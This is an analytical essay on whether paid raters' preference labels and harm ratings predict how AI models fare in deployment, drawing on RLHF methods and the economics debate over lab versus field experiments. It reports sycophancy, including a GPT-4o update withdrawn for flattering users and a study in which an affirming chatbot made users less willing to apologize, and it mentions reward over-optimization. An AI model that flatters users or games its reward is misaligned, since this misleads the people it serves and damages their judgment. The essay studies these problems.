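# Do Rater Judgments Collected in Annotation Settings Predict What Happens in Deployment?

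## Rater judgments, deployment and what prediction means

Companies that build AI language models pay people, called raters, annotators or labelers, to judge what those models write. Some raters read a prompt with two or more responses and choose the one they prefer. Their choice is recorded as a preference label. Others judge whether a prompt or response is harmful, or how harmful it is, and their judgment is recorded as a harm rating. Developers use these labels and ratings to train models and to help decide what to release.

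Raters work in an annotation setting, where somebody else has written the instructions, built the interface, set the pay and the checks, and usually supplied the prompts. In deployment, real people use a model for their own purposes. Asking whether judgments made in an annotation setting predict what happens in deployment raises several empirical questions, because "what happens in deployment" can mean what users choose, whether they come back, how they fare, or how often the model fails.

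### From one prompt to a release

Suppose a user writes that they skipped their sister's wedding for a work trip and that she has stopped speaking to them, then asks whether they were wrong. The developer samples two responses from the model. Response A reassures the user that work obligations are real and the sister will come around. Response B is less comfortable to read, saying that the sister has good reason to be hurt and that an apology would be a start. A rater follows the instruction to pick the more helpful response and chooses A.

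OpenAI's InstructGPT project set the pattern for later work. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, chosen partly by a screening test, and had them rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. Each ranking gives a comparison for every pair of responses, so four responses give six comparisons and nine give 36. The method is still in use, though the models in that paper are long obsolete. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trains the chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta has millions of real conversations to learn from, but the preferences of trained annotators are still the main training signal. This is because data on user behavior stay noisy even after heavy filtering, while the company can control the quality and mix of its preference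 labels. AI models now supply some preference labels too, but the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

One label covers one pair of responses. To reach prompts that no rater has read, the developer trains a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score, r. Training fits the scores to the raters' choices, usually through a formula called the Bradley-Terry model:

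P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the reward model scores response A at 1.8 and response B at 0.7. The difference is 1.1, so the model predicts that raters will prefer A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1.1)), or about 75%. Lambert points out that only the difference matters, so scores of 101.8 and 100.7 give the same prediction. In training, the penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the rater's choice. If the rater picked A, the penalty is 0.29 and the scores shift a little. If the rater picked B, the penalty is 1.39, and training pushes the two scores toward each other about three times as hard as it would have pushed them apart if the rater had picked A.

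A gap of 1.1 between these scores means that about three in four raters would choose A, but it does not measure how much better A is. If every rater notices a small difference in tone, the gap will be large. Factual errors that no rater catches do not affect it. Lambert notes that the chosen answer is only better than the alternative on the screen, and both may be wrong.

Next the developer has the language model write fresh responses to many prompts, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Ouyang and colleagues added a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, to guard against over-optimization, in which training raises the score while actual quality stalls or falls. The choice about the wedding now affects responses on other subjects. If raters tended to pick the reassuring draft, the trained model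 will reassure people about quarrels that no rater read about.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the steps a ChatGPT update went through at the time before full release: automated tests on fixed sets of prompts, hands-on sessions with in-house experts, safety evaluations, red-teaming for the riskier launches, and finally a trial with a small share of users. After release, a person describes a real quarrel to the model. They typically see one response, with no alternative to compare it to, and may act on it. They also know what they meant by the question, while a rater has to guess. Ouyang and colleagues noted that their labelers had not written the prompts and so could misread what users intended.

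### Red-team judgments

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave to find its failures before others do. A red-teamer might tell the same model that they want to frighten the sister into silence, ask for help with the message, and rephrase until the model complies. A rater then scores the exchange, perhaps as yes or no or on a scale from 0 to 100. The score can feed back into training, where the harmful reply becomes the rejected one in a preference pair and a safer reply becomes the preferred one. It can also go to the people who decide on release. Meta does both. Nie and colleagues include safety preferences in their training data, and only models that pass automated evaluation and a red-team review go into production. They also run a milder version of red-teaming, in which annotators challenge a character to break its instructions, tag the violations, and write a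 better reply when both of the model's attempts fail.

Harm ratings are harder to give than preference labels because any harm happens later and somewhere else. Ouyang and colleagues first asked labelers whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. A toxic paragraph can do damage in a chatbot but be useful to someone building a toxicity detector. The researchers switched to narrower questions that a rater can answer from the text alone, such as whether an output contains violent content or denigrates a protected class. The answers describe only the text, so readers of the results must judge for themselves whether it would cause harm.

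A red-team result also doesn't measure how often similar conversations occur in deployment. Suppose 30 of 100 attempts to get the threatening message succeed. If one conversation in 100,000 resembles those attempts, and the model fails at the same rate in them, users will see about three such failures per million conversations. If one in a hundred does, they will see about 3,000, even though the rater's scores are the same.

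### Reliability and predictive validity

Developers check their labels mostly by looking at whether raters agree. Agreement is evidence of reliability, the degree to which repeated measurement of the same thing gives the same answer. Reliability differs from predictive validity, the degree to which a measurement forecasts a later outcome. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality, interviewed 10 researchers who had worked on annotation teams, and concluded that the field commonly reduces quality to agreement. They call it a mistake to treat agreement as proof of validity, because raters can share a misreading. Even reliability is only partly checked, because few studies ask the same rater the same question twice. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of 56 papers that report doing so, out of more than 80,000 in the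 main archive of language-processing research.

Suppose a hundred raters judge the wedding prompt, and all of them understand "helpful" as "makes the user feel better." They all choose response A, and all choose it again a month later, so their labels are perfectly reliable. But if the developer wanted to know which response would help the user make peace with the sister, the labels may be wrong. Hiring another thousand raters from the same pool would then only make the wrong answer look more certain, because averaging removes random error but not the error that raters share. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on whether annotation responses are preferences at all, describes a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative." Such a rater passes every consistency check, so finding the problem requires other tools, such as interviews about how raters understand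 the criteria.

Some reliability is still necessary, since a label that flips at random can't predict anything. But evidence of reliability can be mistaken for evidence about users. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also split their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four of them, and tested on the fifth. The models were 69.6% accurate on the unseen group, compared with 72.4% on the groups they were trained on. This is decent evidence that some contractors' labels can predict other contractors' labels, but none of these figures includes users' judgments.

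A related shortcut is to call labels valid if a model trained on them predicts well. Some of the researchers Harvey and colleagues interviewed held this view, but it is hard to choose what the model should predict. In one case they cite, annotators marked fleeting emotional states in videos of faces, and the practitioners then judged those labels by whether a model built on them could tell if a person was generally sad. Harvey and colleagues recommend naming the prediction task clearly or registering it in advance. Similarly, *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026), on measuring engagement with AI assistants, freezes its forecast before any user in a product test meets the new version, and only then compares it with what users did.

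### Four targets

For the wedding conversation there are at least four outcomes that someone might want the rater's choice to predict.

The target closest to a rater's judgment is the user's own choice, such as which draft the person with the angry sister would pick if shown A and B side by side. Whether that person returns to the product next week is a more distant target, and it also depends on speed, price, habit and the competition. Whether the person is better off is more distant still, and here that might mean whether the siblings are speaking again by the summer. The fourth target is how often the model fails across everything people use it for. That rate depends on the mix of requests as well as on the model, and a choice between two drafts is only indirect evidence of it.

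There is experimental evidence that these don't always move together. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a situation close to the wedding case. In their experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that was either sycophantic, meaning that it affirmed whatever the person had done, or not. People who got the sycophantic version rated its responses about 9% higher in quality and were about 13% more inclined to use it again. They were also about 25% more convinced that they had been in the right, and about 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

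A developer who picked the chatbot with the better quality ratings would thus have been right about which one people were more inclined to use again, but wrong about which one left them more inclined to repair their relationship with the other person. The result is limited as evidence about raters because the participants were judging conversations about their own lives, which paid raters rarely do, and only reported their intentions on a questionnaire. Cheng and colleagues did not observe whether anyone came back or called the other person. Still, the ratings and intentions came from the same people in the same session, so a mismatch between raters and users cannot explain why the ratings matched one intention but not the other.

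Automatic measures also predict live results unevenly. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) compares scores from five offline benchmarks, computed before launch and without rater labels, with the results of live tests on 20 candidate models. Candidates with more rejections in one simulated test tended to have more suggestions dismissed by users in the live tests, with rank correlations of 0.38 in one group of candidates and 0.62 in another (1 would be a perfect match). The paper treats such links as hypotheses about particular outcomes and does not use the benchmarks to rank models overall, which seems right with so few candidates.

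### Live experiments as a yardstick

Checking whether a judgment predicted anything requires observing deployment. The standard tool is the live experiment, or A/B test, in which a company randomly assigns real users to different versions of a product and compares what they do. Because the assignment is random, if users' behavior differs by more than chance would produce, the company can attribute the difference to the version.

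Meta's procedure is typical. Nie and colleagues usually give the new model to 10% of traffic and the current model to another 10%, then spend a week measuring engagement (how often and how much people use the product). "Breadth" is the share of measurement periods in which a user engaged at all, averaged over users. "Depth" is the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at least once. They report each as a percentage lift over the current model. If users of the current model were active in 25% of periods, the largest breadth lift in the paper, 8.8%, would raise that to 27.2%. Depth is harder to interpret because it leaves out people who never engaged, and the model itself can change who those people are. A new model that attracts many casual users could lower average depth without anyone chatting less.

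*Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025) reports that live experiments on recommender systems require millions of users to detect small effects, take weeks, and carry some risk of giving people a worse product in the meantime. Developers therefore use cheap offline estimates to narrow down the candidates and test only the remaining ones on users. This is a large part of why rater judgments matter commercially. Filtering candidates this way also hides some of the raters' errors, because a model they wrongly rejected never reaches the live test that would have shown the mistake.

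The more serious limit is that a live experiment records users' behavior, which may not reflect their welfare. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model looked good in offline evaluations, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like it, judging by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A few expert testers reported that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI relied on the quantitative results and finished the rollout on April 25. It began withdrawing the update on April 28 because the model was flattering users, validating their doubts and fueling their anger. The company had no deployment test for sycophancy, and it concluded that its A/B tests lacked the signals to reveal it.

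One episode cannot establish that expert hunches are more reliable than experiments, and the testers' complaint was vague enough that acting on it would have been hard to justify. But the episode does affect how to score raters. If a panel of raters had marked the update down before launch, a comparison with the A/B test would have counted them as wrong.

Tests can easily miss rare failures. If a model fails dangerously once in a million conversations, a test covering 100,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of containing no such failure. Even when one does occur, a usage log records only that a conversation took place, so someone still has to read the conversation and judge whether it went wrong.

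## When laboratory behavior carries over to the field

Economists have argued for about twenty years over whether behavior in laboratory experiments predicts what people do in shops, workplaces and charities, a problem much like the one that raters pose. People in a laboratory experiment know that a researcher is watching, work on a task that the researcher designed, and have volunteered to be there. Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, proposed a model of when laboratory and field behavior should differ and in which direction. Most of their evidence concerns social preferences, meaning people's willingness to give up money for fairness, trust or somebody else's benefit.

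### A model of choice under observation

In the model, a person chooses the action a that gives the highest value of

U(a, v, n, s) = M(a, v, n, s) + W(a, v)

U is utility, or how much the person wants the outcome overall. W is the part that comes from money. It depends on the action and on v, the stakes, or how much money the decision involves. M is the moral part, which falls when people do something they consider wrong or out of character. It also depends on the stakes, since a selfish act hurts others more when the sums are larger. The other influences on M are n, the strength of the social norms and laws against the action, and s, the amount of scrutiny.

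When a choice has no moral side, such as choosing between a stock fund and a bond fund, only wealth (W) matters. When the most profitable action is morally objectionable, people give up some profit to act more morally, and they give up more when the norm against the action is stronger or they are under closer scrutiny.

The dictator game, a standard experiment on generosity, is a simple example. One player receives $10 and decides how much to give to a stranger, who has no say. Suppose the player's utility is a − k(a − 5)², where a is the number of dollars kept and the second term is a moral penalty for departing from an even split of $5. Utility peaks at a = 5 + 1/(2k). If k is 0.1 in private, the player keeps all $10. If an experimenter's presence raises k to 0.25, the same player keeps $7 and gives $3, so the laboratory result greatly overstates the player's generosity in private.

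The formula is only an illustration, because Levitt and List don't specify the shape of M. The effect of stakes depends on that shape. They expect money to count for more as the stakes rise, but they allow for exceptions, and this formula produces one. With $100 to divide, an even split of $50 and k at 0.25, the player keeps $52 and gives away almost half.

Levitt and List name five factors besides simple monetary calculation that affect behavior in a laboratory: moral considerations, scrutiny, context, participants' self-selection, and stakes. Context includes what participants bring with them. Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran nearly identical games in 15 small-scale societies and got very different results. The Orma, for instance, saw that one game resembled the harambee, in which households contribute to a local road or school, and gave generously.

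People are usually watched more closely in a laboratory than in a market, so the model predicts that experiments will exaggerate generosity. It predicts that experiments will understate generosity when people are watched more closely in the real setting. People may behave better in front of their children or on television than in front of an experimenter, and Levitt and List expect more altruism among family and close friends than among the strangers in a typical experiment.

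### Card dealers, dictators and donors

The best-known evidence comes from List's experiments with sports-card dealers. List first had experienced traders play a gift exchange game in a laboratory, in which a buyer offers a price and the seller then chooses the quality of the good. Higher quality costs the seller money, and sellers didn't have to reward generous buyers, but those who received higher offers supplied better quality. List then replaced the abstract good with real baseball cards. Dealers could easily have passed off poor cards, because small flaws greatly affect a card's value and untrained buyers can hardly see them. Professional graders assessed the cards afterwards and found that dealers had again supplied better cards in return for higher offers.

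In the last version, List sent buyers onto the floor of a sports-card show to make similar offers to dealers who did not know about the experiment. Dealers gave better cards for higher offers only when their reputation was at risk. When they thought that a buyer could not get the card graded, or was unlikely to come back, price had little relation to quality. *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics* (Al-Ubaydli and List, 2013) adds that, at the same prices, quality was much lower on the floor than in the laboratory. It also describes a version that List ran in a setting resembling the market, where dealers knew about the study and behaved as they had in the laboratory. This suggests that the difference came more from awareness of the study than from the surroundings.

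Dictator games allow a tighter test of how being observed affects people, because a researcher can change who sees the choice and leave the rest of the game alone. In 1994 Hoffman, McCabe, Shachat and Smith ran the game with $10 to divide. Under ordinary conditions, 22 of 48 dictators (46%) gave at least $3. When not even the experimenter could learn who had given what, 12 of 77 did (16%). Levitt and List take this as a sign that much of the giving was for the observer's benefit. They note in a footnote that data from two other teams (Bolton, Zwick and Katok; Laury and Taylor) cast doubt on the result. They also mention that elaborate precautions to secure anonymity may lead participants to think the experimenter expects them to behave badly.

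Benz and Meier compared the same people in both settings. The University of Zurich asks its students to contribute to two social funds. Benz and Meier gave students money in a laboratory and asked them to donate to the same two funds. There was some positive correlation between what a student gave in the two settings, but laboratory donations were a very poor guide to how much students gave outside the laboratory. Students who had never contributed before gave 60% of their laboratory money according to Levitt and List, who cite an early version of the study, and 75% according to Al-Ubaydli and List. Students who contributed nothing in the two years after the experiment had still given more than half. Scrutiny may explain the gap, but the laboratory money was also a gift from the experimenter, and people may be freer with such money than with their own.

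The evidence on stakes is mixed. When Carpenter, Verhoogen and Burks raised the sum in a dictator game from $10 to $100, the median offer fell from 40% of the money ($4) to 20% ($20). Cherry, Frykblom and Shogren found no perceptible difference in offers between stakes of $10 and $40. Levitt and List call the results only partially consistent with their model.

People who take part in a laboratory study may differ from those who decline. Some of the card dealers turned down List's invitation to the laboratory and later sold cards to his buyers without knowing who the buyers were working for. These dealers were less generous than those who had accepted, but there were too few of them to rule out chance. Slonim and colleagues studied a larger sample of 892 economics students, most of whom had answered a survey before any of them decided whether to come to a laboratory session. Al-Ubaydli and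 List report that Slonim and colleagues estimated that the session over-represented students with less money, more free time, more intellectual interest and more history of volunteering, by over two to one in each case.

### Camerer's reply

The experimental economist Colin Camerer wrote the most prominent defense of laboratory experiments. Kessler and Vesterlund (2015) summarize it in *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments*, and Al-Ubaydli and List quote it at length in order to rebut it. Camerer distinguishes a scientific view, in which researchers use experiments to find general principles and need not match any particular outside setting, from a policy view, in which the match is crucial. AI developers can't defend their labels with the scientific view, because they collect them to improve a specific product for the people who use it.

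Camerer's other arguments apply more directly to raters. He points out that researchers can make an experiment resemble the setting of interest by raising the stakes, recruiting professionals or adding context. Most features of a laboratory can be changed in this way, except conspicuous observation, which rules on human subjects generally require. Camerer maintains that there is no replicated evidence of results failing to carry over when researchers have deliberately matched the laboratory to the field. He also compared estimates of loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains, and of people's preference for immediate rewards. The estimates differed about as much between laboratories, and between field settings, as they did between the laboratory and the field. If that holds generally, critics are mistaking ordinary variation between studies for an effect of the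 laboratory.

Camerer also obtained List's sports-card data and reached a different conclusion. By Al-Ubaydli and List's account, he focused on the data for which he thought laboratory and field conditions were most alike, applied different statistical tests, and found that some of the differences went from significant to marginal. He also noted that dealers rewarded high offers more strongly in some field conditions than in the laboratory.

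Al-Ubaydli and List answer that List had designed the study to produce that result. He compared local dealers, who expect to see a customer again, with dealers from elsewhere, and collected data before a grading service was announced, after the announcement, and after the service arrived. Dealers with a reputation to protect had good reason to reward high offers. Al-Ubaydli and List object that Camerer set aside hundreds of observations, including the sales before the announcement, when neither group rewarded high offers. They also got different results on two of Camerer's three tests, although they concede that this barely affects his argument.

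Both sides accept that dealers supplied worse cards on the floor at the same prices. It is less certain that the link between price and quality also disappears there, because that depends on which field sales are treated as comparable. All of this evidence comes from one small market.

A study of recreational fishermen by Stoop and colleagues partly supports both sides. They ran a standard cooperation game in the field, in which players can contribute to a common benefit or leave that to others. They found little cooperation, although laboratory players usually cooperate a good deal. They then changed one feature at a time. Running the game the same way in both places produced roughly the same result, as Camerer would expect. Changing the nature of the task changed behavior dramatically, even though the two tasks were equivalent in theory. Matching the laboratory to the field seems to work,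 but a researcher may not know in advance which features need to match.

The two sides have also drawn opposite lessons from one experiment on pay. Gneezy and List gave some workers an unexpected gift on a six-hour job, which raised their output at first, but the effect was gone by the fourth hour. Camerer counts the first hour as a success for laboratory experiments, whose sessions last about that long. Al-Ubaydli and List count the later hours as a failure, because economists had used the laboratory results to explain wages and unemployment. Both readings fit the data. Similarly, a rater who judges a single exchange could be right about a user's first reaction but wrong about the same user a month later.

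### Direction and size

Kessler and Vesterlund think much of this debate focuses on the wrong question. Most experimenters want to know whether a change raises or lowers an outcome, and few expect the size of the effect to be the same elsewhere. Levitt and List largely agree. They wrote that the laboratory's qualitative findings probably carry over even where the sizes of its effects do not.

The direction of an effect carries over to the field under weaker conditions than its size does. Let Y = f(X1, X2, ..., XN), where X1 is what the experimenter changes and the other Xs are everything else that affects the outcome, including scrutiny and stakes. Kessler and Vesterlund use Falk and Heckman's conditions for the size to carry over. The function must be separable in X1, so that the other factors don't alter X1's effect, and Y must be linear in X1, so that the starting level of X1 doesn't matter.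 For the direction to carry over, Y only has to keep moving in one direction as X1 rises, and the other factors must not reverse that direction.

This looks encouraging for preference labels, because a developer choosing between two responses needs to know only which one users would prefer, not by how much.

But two responses sampled from a language model usually differ in several ways at once. Suppose response A is one point warmer than response B and one point less accurate. Raters who weight warmth twice as heavily as accuracy will prefer A, while users with the opposite weights will prefer B. Both groups value warmth and accuracy, so the direction of each effect carries over, but the raters still choose the response that users like less. An experimenter can avoid this problem by changing one thing at a time.

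Kessler and Vesterlund also describe a reversal between laboratory and field results for all-pay charity auctions, in which everybody pays their bid, including the losers. Laboratory experiments suggested that these auctions raise more money than other methods, but in field studies they raised less because potential donors stayed away. The laboratory studies had assumed that everyone would take part. Raters similarly have to read both responses to the end, while a user can close the app.

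In the other case, Dutch auctions, where the price falls until someone accepts it, earned less than sealed-bid auctions in the laboratory but more in the field. The early laboratory auctions used a clock that lowered the price every second, while the field auctions lowered it by about 5% a day. Katok and Kwasnica later produced both results in a laboratory by changing how fast the price fell.

Kessler and Vesterlund think the experiments in these cases left out an important condition, and they do not blame laboratory methods as such. Their view suggests that a developer whose test ranked two models wrongly could look for the missing condition and add it to the test.

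Developers also use labels in ways that depend on magnitude, such as when they measure a red-team success rate or the gap between two reward-model scores. Training pushes a model well beyond the responses that raters compared. For example, raters and users may both like a little more reassurance, but that isn't evidence that either group wants a model that reassures everyone about everything.

### Correlations across many studies

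*Research in the Psychological Laboratory* (Anderson, Lindsay and Bushman, 1999) compared laboratory and field results on 38 topics, including aggression, leadership style and memory, and found considerable agreement. The comparisons came from 21 meta-analyses, which are studies that pool the results of earlier ones. *Revisiting Truth or Triviality* (Mitchell, 2012) extended the work to 217 comparisons from 82 meta-analyses and found that the agreement depended heavily on the subject. Laboratory results were most reliable in industrial and organizational psychology, the study of people at work. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Great Results in the Psych Lab*, the effect outside the laboratory went in the opposite direction in 30 of the 217 comparisons (about 14%), and most of those cases came from social psychology.

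Kessler and Vesterlund wrote that they knew of no evidence that the differences under debate, such as scrutiny, reverse the direction of an effect. Mitchell's count shows that reversals do happen, but it doesn't refute them because it doesn't identify the cause. According to The Psychologist's summary of Mitchell's paper, social psychology probably did poorly in part because its laboratory effects are often small, and small effects reverse more easily. By the same logic, a response that 55% of raters prefer is much more likely to lose among users than one that 90% prefer.

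Coppock and Green (2015), in *Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field*, compared experiments that researchers had run in parallel in the laboratory and the field, including List's with the card dealers. Across 21 pairs of effects, they found a rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that the effects had exactly the same order in both settings. They also reported an ordinary correlation of 0.80 after correcting for measurement noise, but a later *Errata* note lowered it to 0.73 and left the rank correlation unchanged. Coppock and Green warn that the true agreement may differ because researchers choose which settings to compare ad hoc and publish results selectively.

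Predictions about individuals are much less reliable. In *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015) followed the same participants over three days in one week. On the first day, participants rated how often they had done 20 kinds of good deed, such as giving to charity or carrying a stranger's belongings. On the second, they played seven games about sharing, trust and cooperation, and were paid real money for one game picked at random. On the third, they came in for an unrelated task and, on the way out, met one of five staged situations in which they could give money or help someone.

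Behavior in the games did not explain the good deeds that participants reported or what they did as they left. Earlier results had been more favorable. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez counted seven earlier studies that found significant correlations with field behavior, five that found none and 14 with mixed results. The published version, Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez (2019), adds a meta-analysis and keeps the negative conclusion.

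Some of this failure probably comes from noise. Whether someone helps a stranger on one occasion is an unreliable measure of how helpful they are, so even a good test would correlate weakly with it. It was also unclear which real situations the games should predict. Navarro-Martinez and Pirla were still compiling expert opinion on this in 2025, in *Searching for the external validity of social preference games*.

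The two sets of results can differ because they correlate different things. Coppock and Green asked whether changes that have large effects on laboratory participants also have large effects on people outside the laboratory. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez asked whether people who are generous in a game are also generous on the street. A preference label is closer to the first kind of evidence, because the developer wants to know the average effect of replacing response B with response A, not how any particular rater would behave as a user. The more encouraging literature is therefore more relevant, provided that paid judgments about text are comparable to the choices in those experiments.

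List found a similar split in open-air markets, where he studied whether sellers stuck to secret agreements to fix prices. Al-Ubaydli and List report that the overall rate of cheating in the real market was closest to the rate among students in an abstract laboratory game. But that kind of game was a weak predictor of which sellers would cheat, and the sellers' behavior in more realistic versions predicted it better. This shows that a test can match a group's average without predicting what individuals will do, though the individual comparison included only 17 sellers and is suggestive at best.

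### From the laboratory to the annotation setting

Levitt and List's model can also describe annotation, though this is an interpretation. The evidence behind the model comes from experiments on sharing money and honoring strangers' trust, none of which asked anyone which of two texts was better. For a rater, the action a is the label, and W is the pay for the label minus the effort of producing it. M includes the wish to do an honest job and follow the guidelines, and it matters more when the instructions are firm (n) and reviewers check the work (s). For a user choosing between two responses, W is the value of the answer, such as whether the code runs or the user's sister accepts the apology.

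Scrutiny therefore plays a different role in annotation than in dictator games. Dictators who act in private still care about the money, so hiding their choices from the experimenter should reveal what they do when nobody is looking. A rater in private has no interest in the answer. Suppose a job pays $1 per comparison, and a careful reading takes six minutes while a guess takes one. Careful work earns $10 an hour and guessing earns $60. Without checks, guessing gives the rater a higher W, so removing scrutiny doesn't bring the labels closer to what users want.

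Checks make raters read, but they also pull labels toward whatever the checkers reward. If reviewers enforce written guidelines, labels are likely to overstate how much users like the qualities the guidelines praise, such as caution or balance. A rater whose instructions warn against flattery might choose the frank reply about the missed wedding, while many users in private would choose the reassuring one. If the company rewards agreement between raters, raters do best by guessing the popular answer. The model therefore predicts an error whose direction depends on the company's rules. That error may even be welcome, because a rater who follows a rule against flattery could judge well which reply helps users, even if they predict users' choices poorly.

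List (2026), in *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments*, breaks the gap between a laboratory effect and the corresponding field effect into four parts:

laboratory effect − field effect = population + environment + scrutiny + participation

Population error comes from studying the wrong people, environment error from using an artificial task, scrutiny error from participants knowing about the study, and participation error from including only people who agree to take part. List sorts experiments into four types. Laboratory experiments have all four sources of error, and each step from there toward the natural field experiment removes at least one. The last column of the table gives a rough equivalent for language models.

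| Type of experiment | Remaining sources of error | Rough equivalent for language models |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Population, environment, scrutiny, participation | Contractors compare responses to supplied prompts |
| Artefactual field | Environment, scrutiny, participation | Recruited users compare responses to supplied prompts |
| Framed field | Scrutiny, participation | Request owners, the people who had the need behind a prompt, knowingly take part in a study during their normal use |
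| Natural field | None within the group studied | A live experiment on users who don't know about it |

Even the last type covers only the people and period studied. In List's example, a retailer that learns about its Atlanta customers in 2026 still has to guess about Phoenix in 2030. He also defends the laboratory, because researchers can impose conditions there that would not arise in a market. Developers have a similar reason to keep raters, who can judge a dangerous response before any user receives it.

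List's work suggests that hiring raters who resemble a developer's users may not be the most important way to improve predictions. In an earlier paper, *Field Experiments*, he argued that for many laboratory games a realistic environment matters more than a representative group of people. His 2026 paper cites an analysis by Holzmeister and colleagues of 86 studies of research methods, in which results varied more with design and analysis than with population. If the same is true of annotation, recruiting real users to judge somebody else's prompts under the company's instructions would leave much of the gap between ratings and deployment in place.

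## Paid raters and people judging their own requests

Unlike the person who wrote the prompt, a paid rater doesn't know what the request was for and works for someone who sets the pay and checks the labels. Developers can change the pay and the checks, but the missing knowledge is harder to get because only the person who wrote the prompt has it.

### What the pay and the checks reward

In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026), Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues hired 124 people through Prolific, a website for short paid research tasks. Each person was paid a flat £3.75 to read ten conversations in which one person recommended films to another, and to score each conversation on 18 qualities such as accuracy and rapport. The median time was about 23 minutes, which works out to nearly £10 an hour and less than eight seconds per score,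 including reading time. Raters could earn more per hour by working faster, which encouraged snap judgments.

To guard against this, the researchers hid two items in the form that told raters which answer to select, planted one conversation of known low quality in each batch, and looked for implausibly fast work. They discarded seven submissions. These checks can catch people who don't read, but a rater can pass them without judging the other conversations as the person seeking a film would. Even after the filtering, only 12% to 30% of the variation in single scores, depending on the quality being rated, reflected differences between conversations. Averaging the scores of about five raters raised those figures to between 41% and 69%. Scores for many of the qualities also rose and fell together, as if raters had filled in the form from one overall impression.

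Planted items influence labels more when the right answer is a matter of opinion. For example, someone at the company has to decide whether a joke about religion is acceptable. Raters who want to keep the job will learn that person's view and will probably apply it to the ungraded items too.

Agreement checks push raters to give similar ratings. *Interpersonal Memory Matters* (2025), on chatbots that draw on past conversations, made annotators redo a day's batch if their agreement fell below 0.6. Their final agreement was 0.70, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. That figure is hard to interpret because annotators who had learned to predict each other's ratings would also reach it.

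Suppose 60% of raters privately prefer the reassuring reply about the missed wedding. If they all label honestly, the reward model would learn a gap of about 0.4 between the two replies' scores. If the check leads half of the other raters to switch, 80% would choose the reassuring reply and the gap would grow to about 1.4. The labels would be more reliable, but they would exaggerate how much people like reassurance.

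Written guidelines shift labels toward the qualities they name. This is partly because a reviewer can easily check whether a rater applied a rule about length, sources or tone, but can't easily check whether the answer would have helped anyone.

Researchers also shape the data by discarding labels after collecting them. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) dropped 151 of 972 judgments because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other odd behavior. Ten participants repeated their judgments three days later. They favored the same response 73.9% of the time when they had first called it much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better. The researchers tested models only on the clear preferences, which makes the test less noisy but leaves out the close calls that users will still encounter.

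### Working conditions and the rater's state

Checks like these can miss errors that raters share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that working conditions could cause such errors. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is training on preference labels.) They define a rater's state as mood, attention and emotional control while labeling. They hypothesize that sustained strain leads raters to prefer replies that validate the user immediately and delay advice. The strain might come from distressing prompts in the preference task or carry over from safety labeling the same raters do on other days.

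If a share f of labels comes from strained raters, and strain raises their chance of choosing the validating reply by δ, the overall chance rises from p to p + fδ. With f at 20% and δ at 15 percentage points, a 50% chance becomes 53%.

The shift adds about 0.12 to the reward model's score gap. Its effect on the trained model depends on λ, the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of the validating reply by e^(0.12/λ), which is 1.13 when λ is 1 and 3.3 when λ is 0.1.

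Shared conditions would also make a large workforce less informative than it looks. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and labels within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

All these values are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no data on how strain affects preference labels, and the documented cases of strain come mainly from content moderation and safety labeling. The most direct test of their idea would be to check whether raters' preference for validation grows with exposure to disturbing material, but only companies have the records needed to do this.

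The paper proposes a way to audit finished models. An auditor would give a model 200 prompts, some about grief, abuse or loneliness and others neutral or on the border of safety rules, and measure features such as how early validation appears in each reply. The planned pilot would compare three successive training stages of one open model to test whether the measurements work. Even a clear pattern wouldn't show that strained raters caused it, because a company may have chosen a warm style. The framework is a good reason to record raters' hours, breaks and earlier assignments alongside their labels, but it doesn't estimate how large the problem is.

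### Whether higher stakes improve judgment

Paying more for good work might help if raters are hurried or careless. In *Cognitive Biases* (2023), Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested how very large payments affect judgment errors. They recruited 1,236 students in Nairobi, who first answered two questions with no bonus and then two more for a bonus of either $1.30 or $130, the larger of which was more than the typical participant's monthly income.

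The questions had correct answers but were well known for misleading people. In one, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 shillings, but 10 comes to mind first. A harder question was how likely a woman with a positive mammogram is to have breast cancer. In that question, 1% of women screened have breast cancer, and the test is positive for 80% of those who have it and 9.6% of those who don't. The answer is about 7.8%, and people usually guess much higher.

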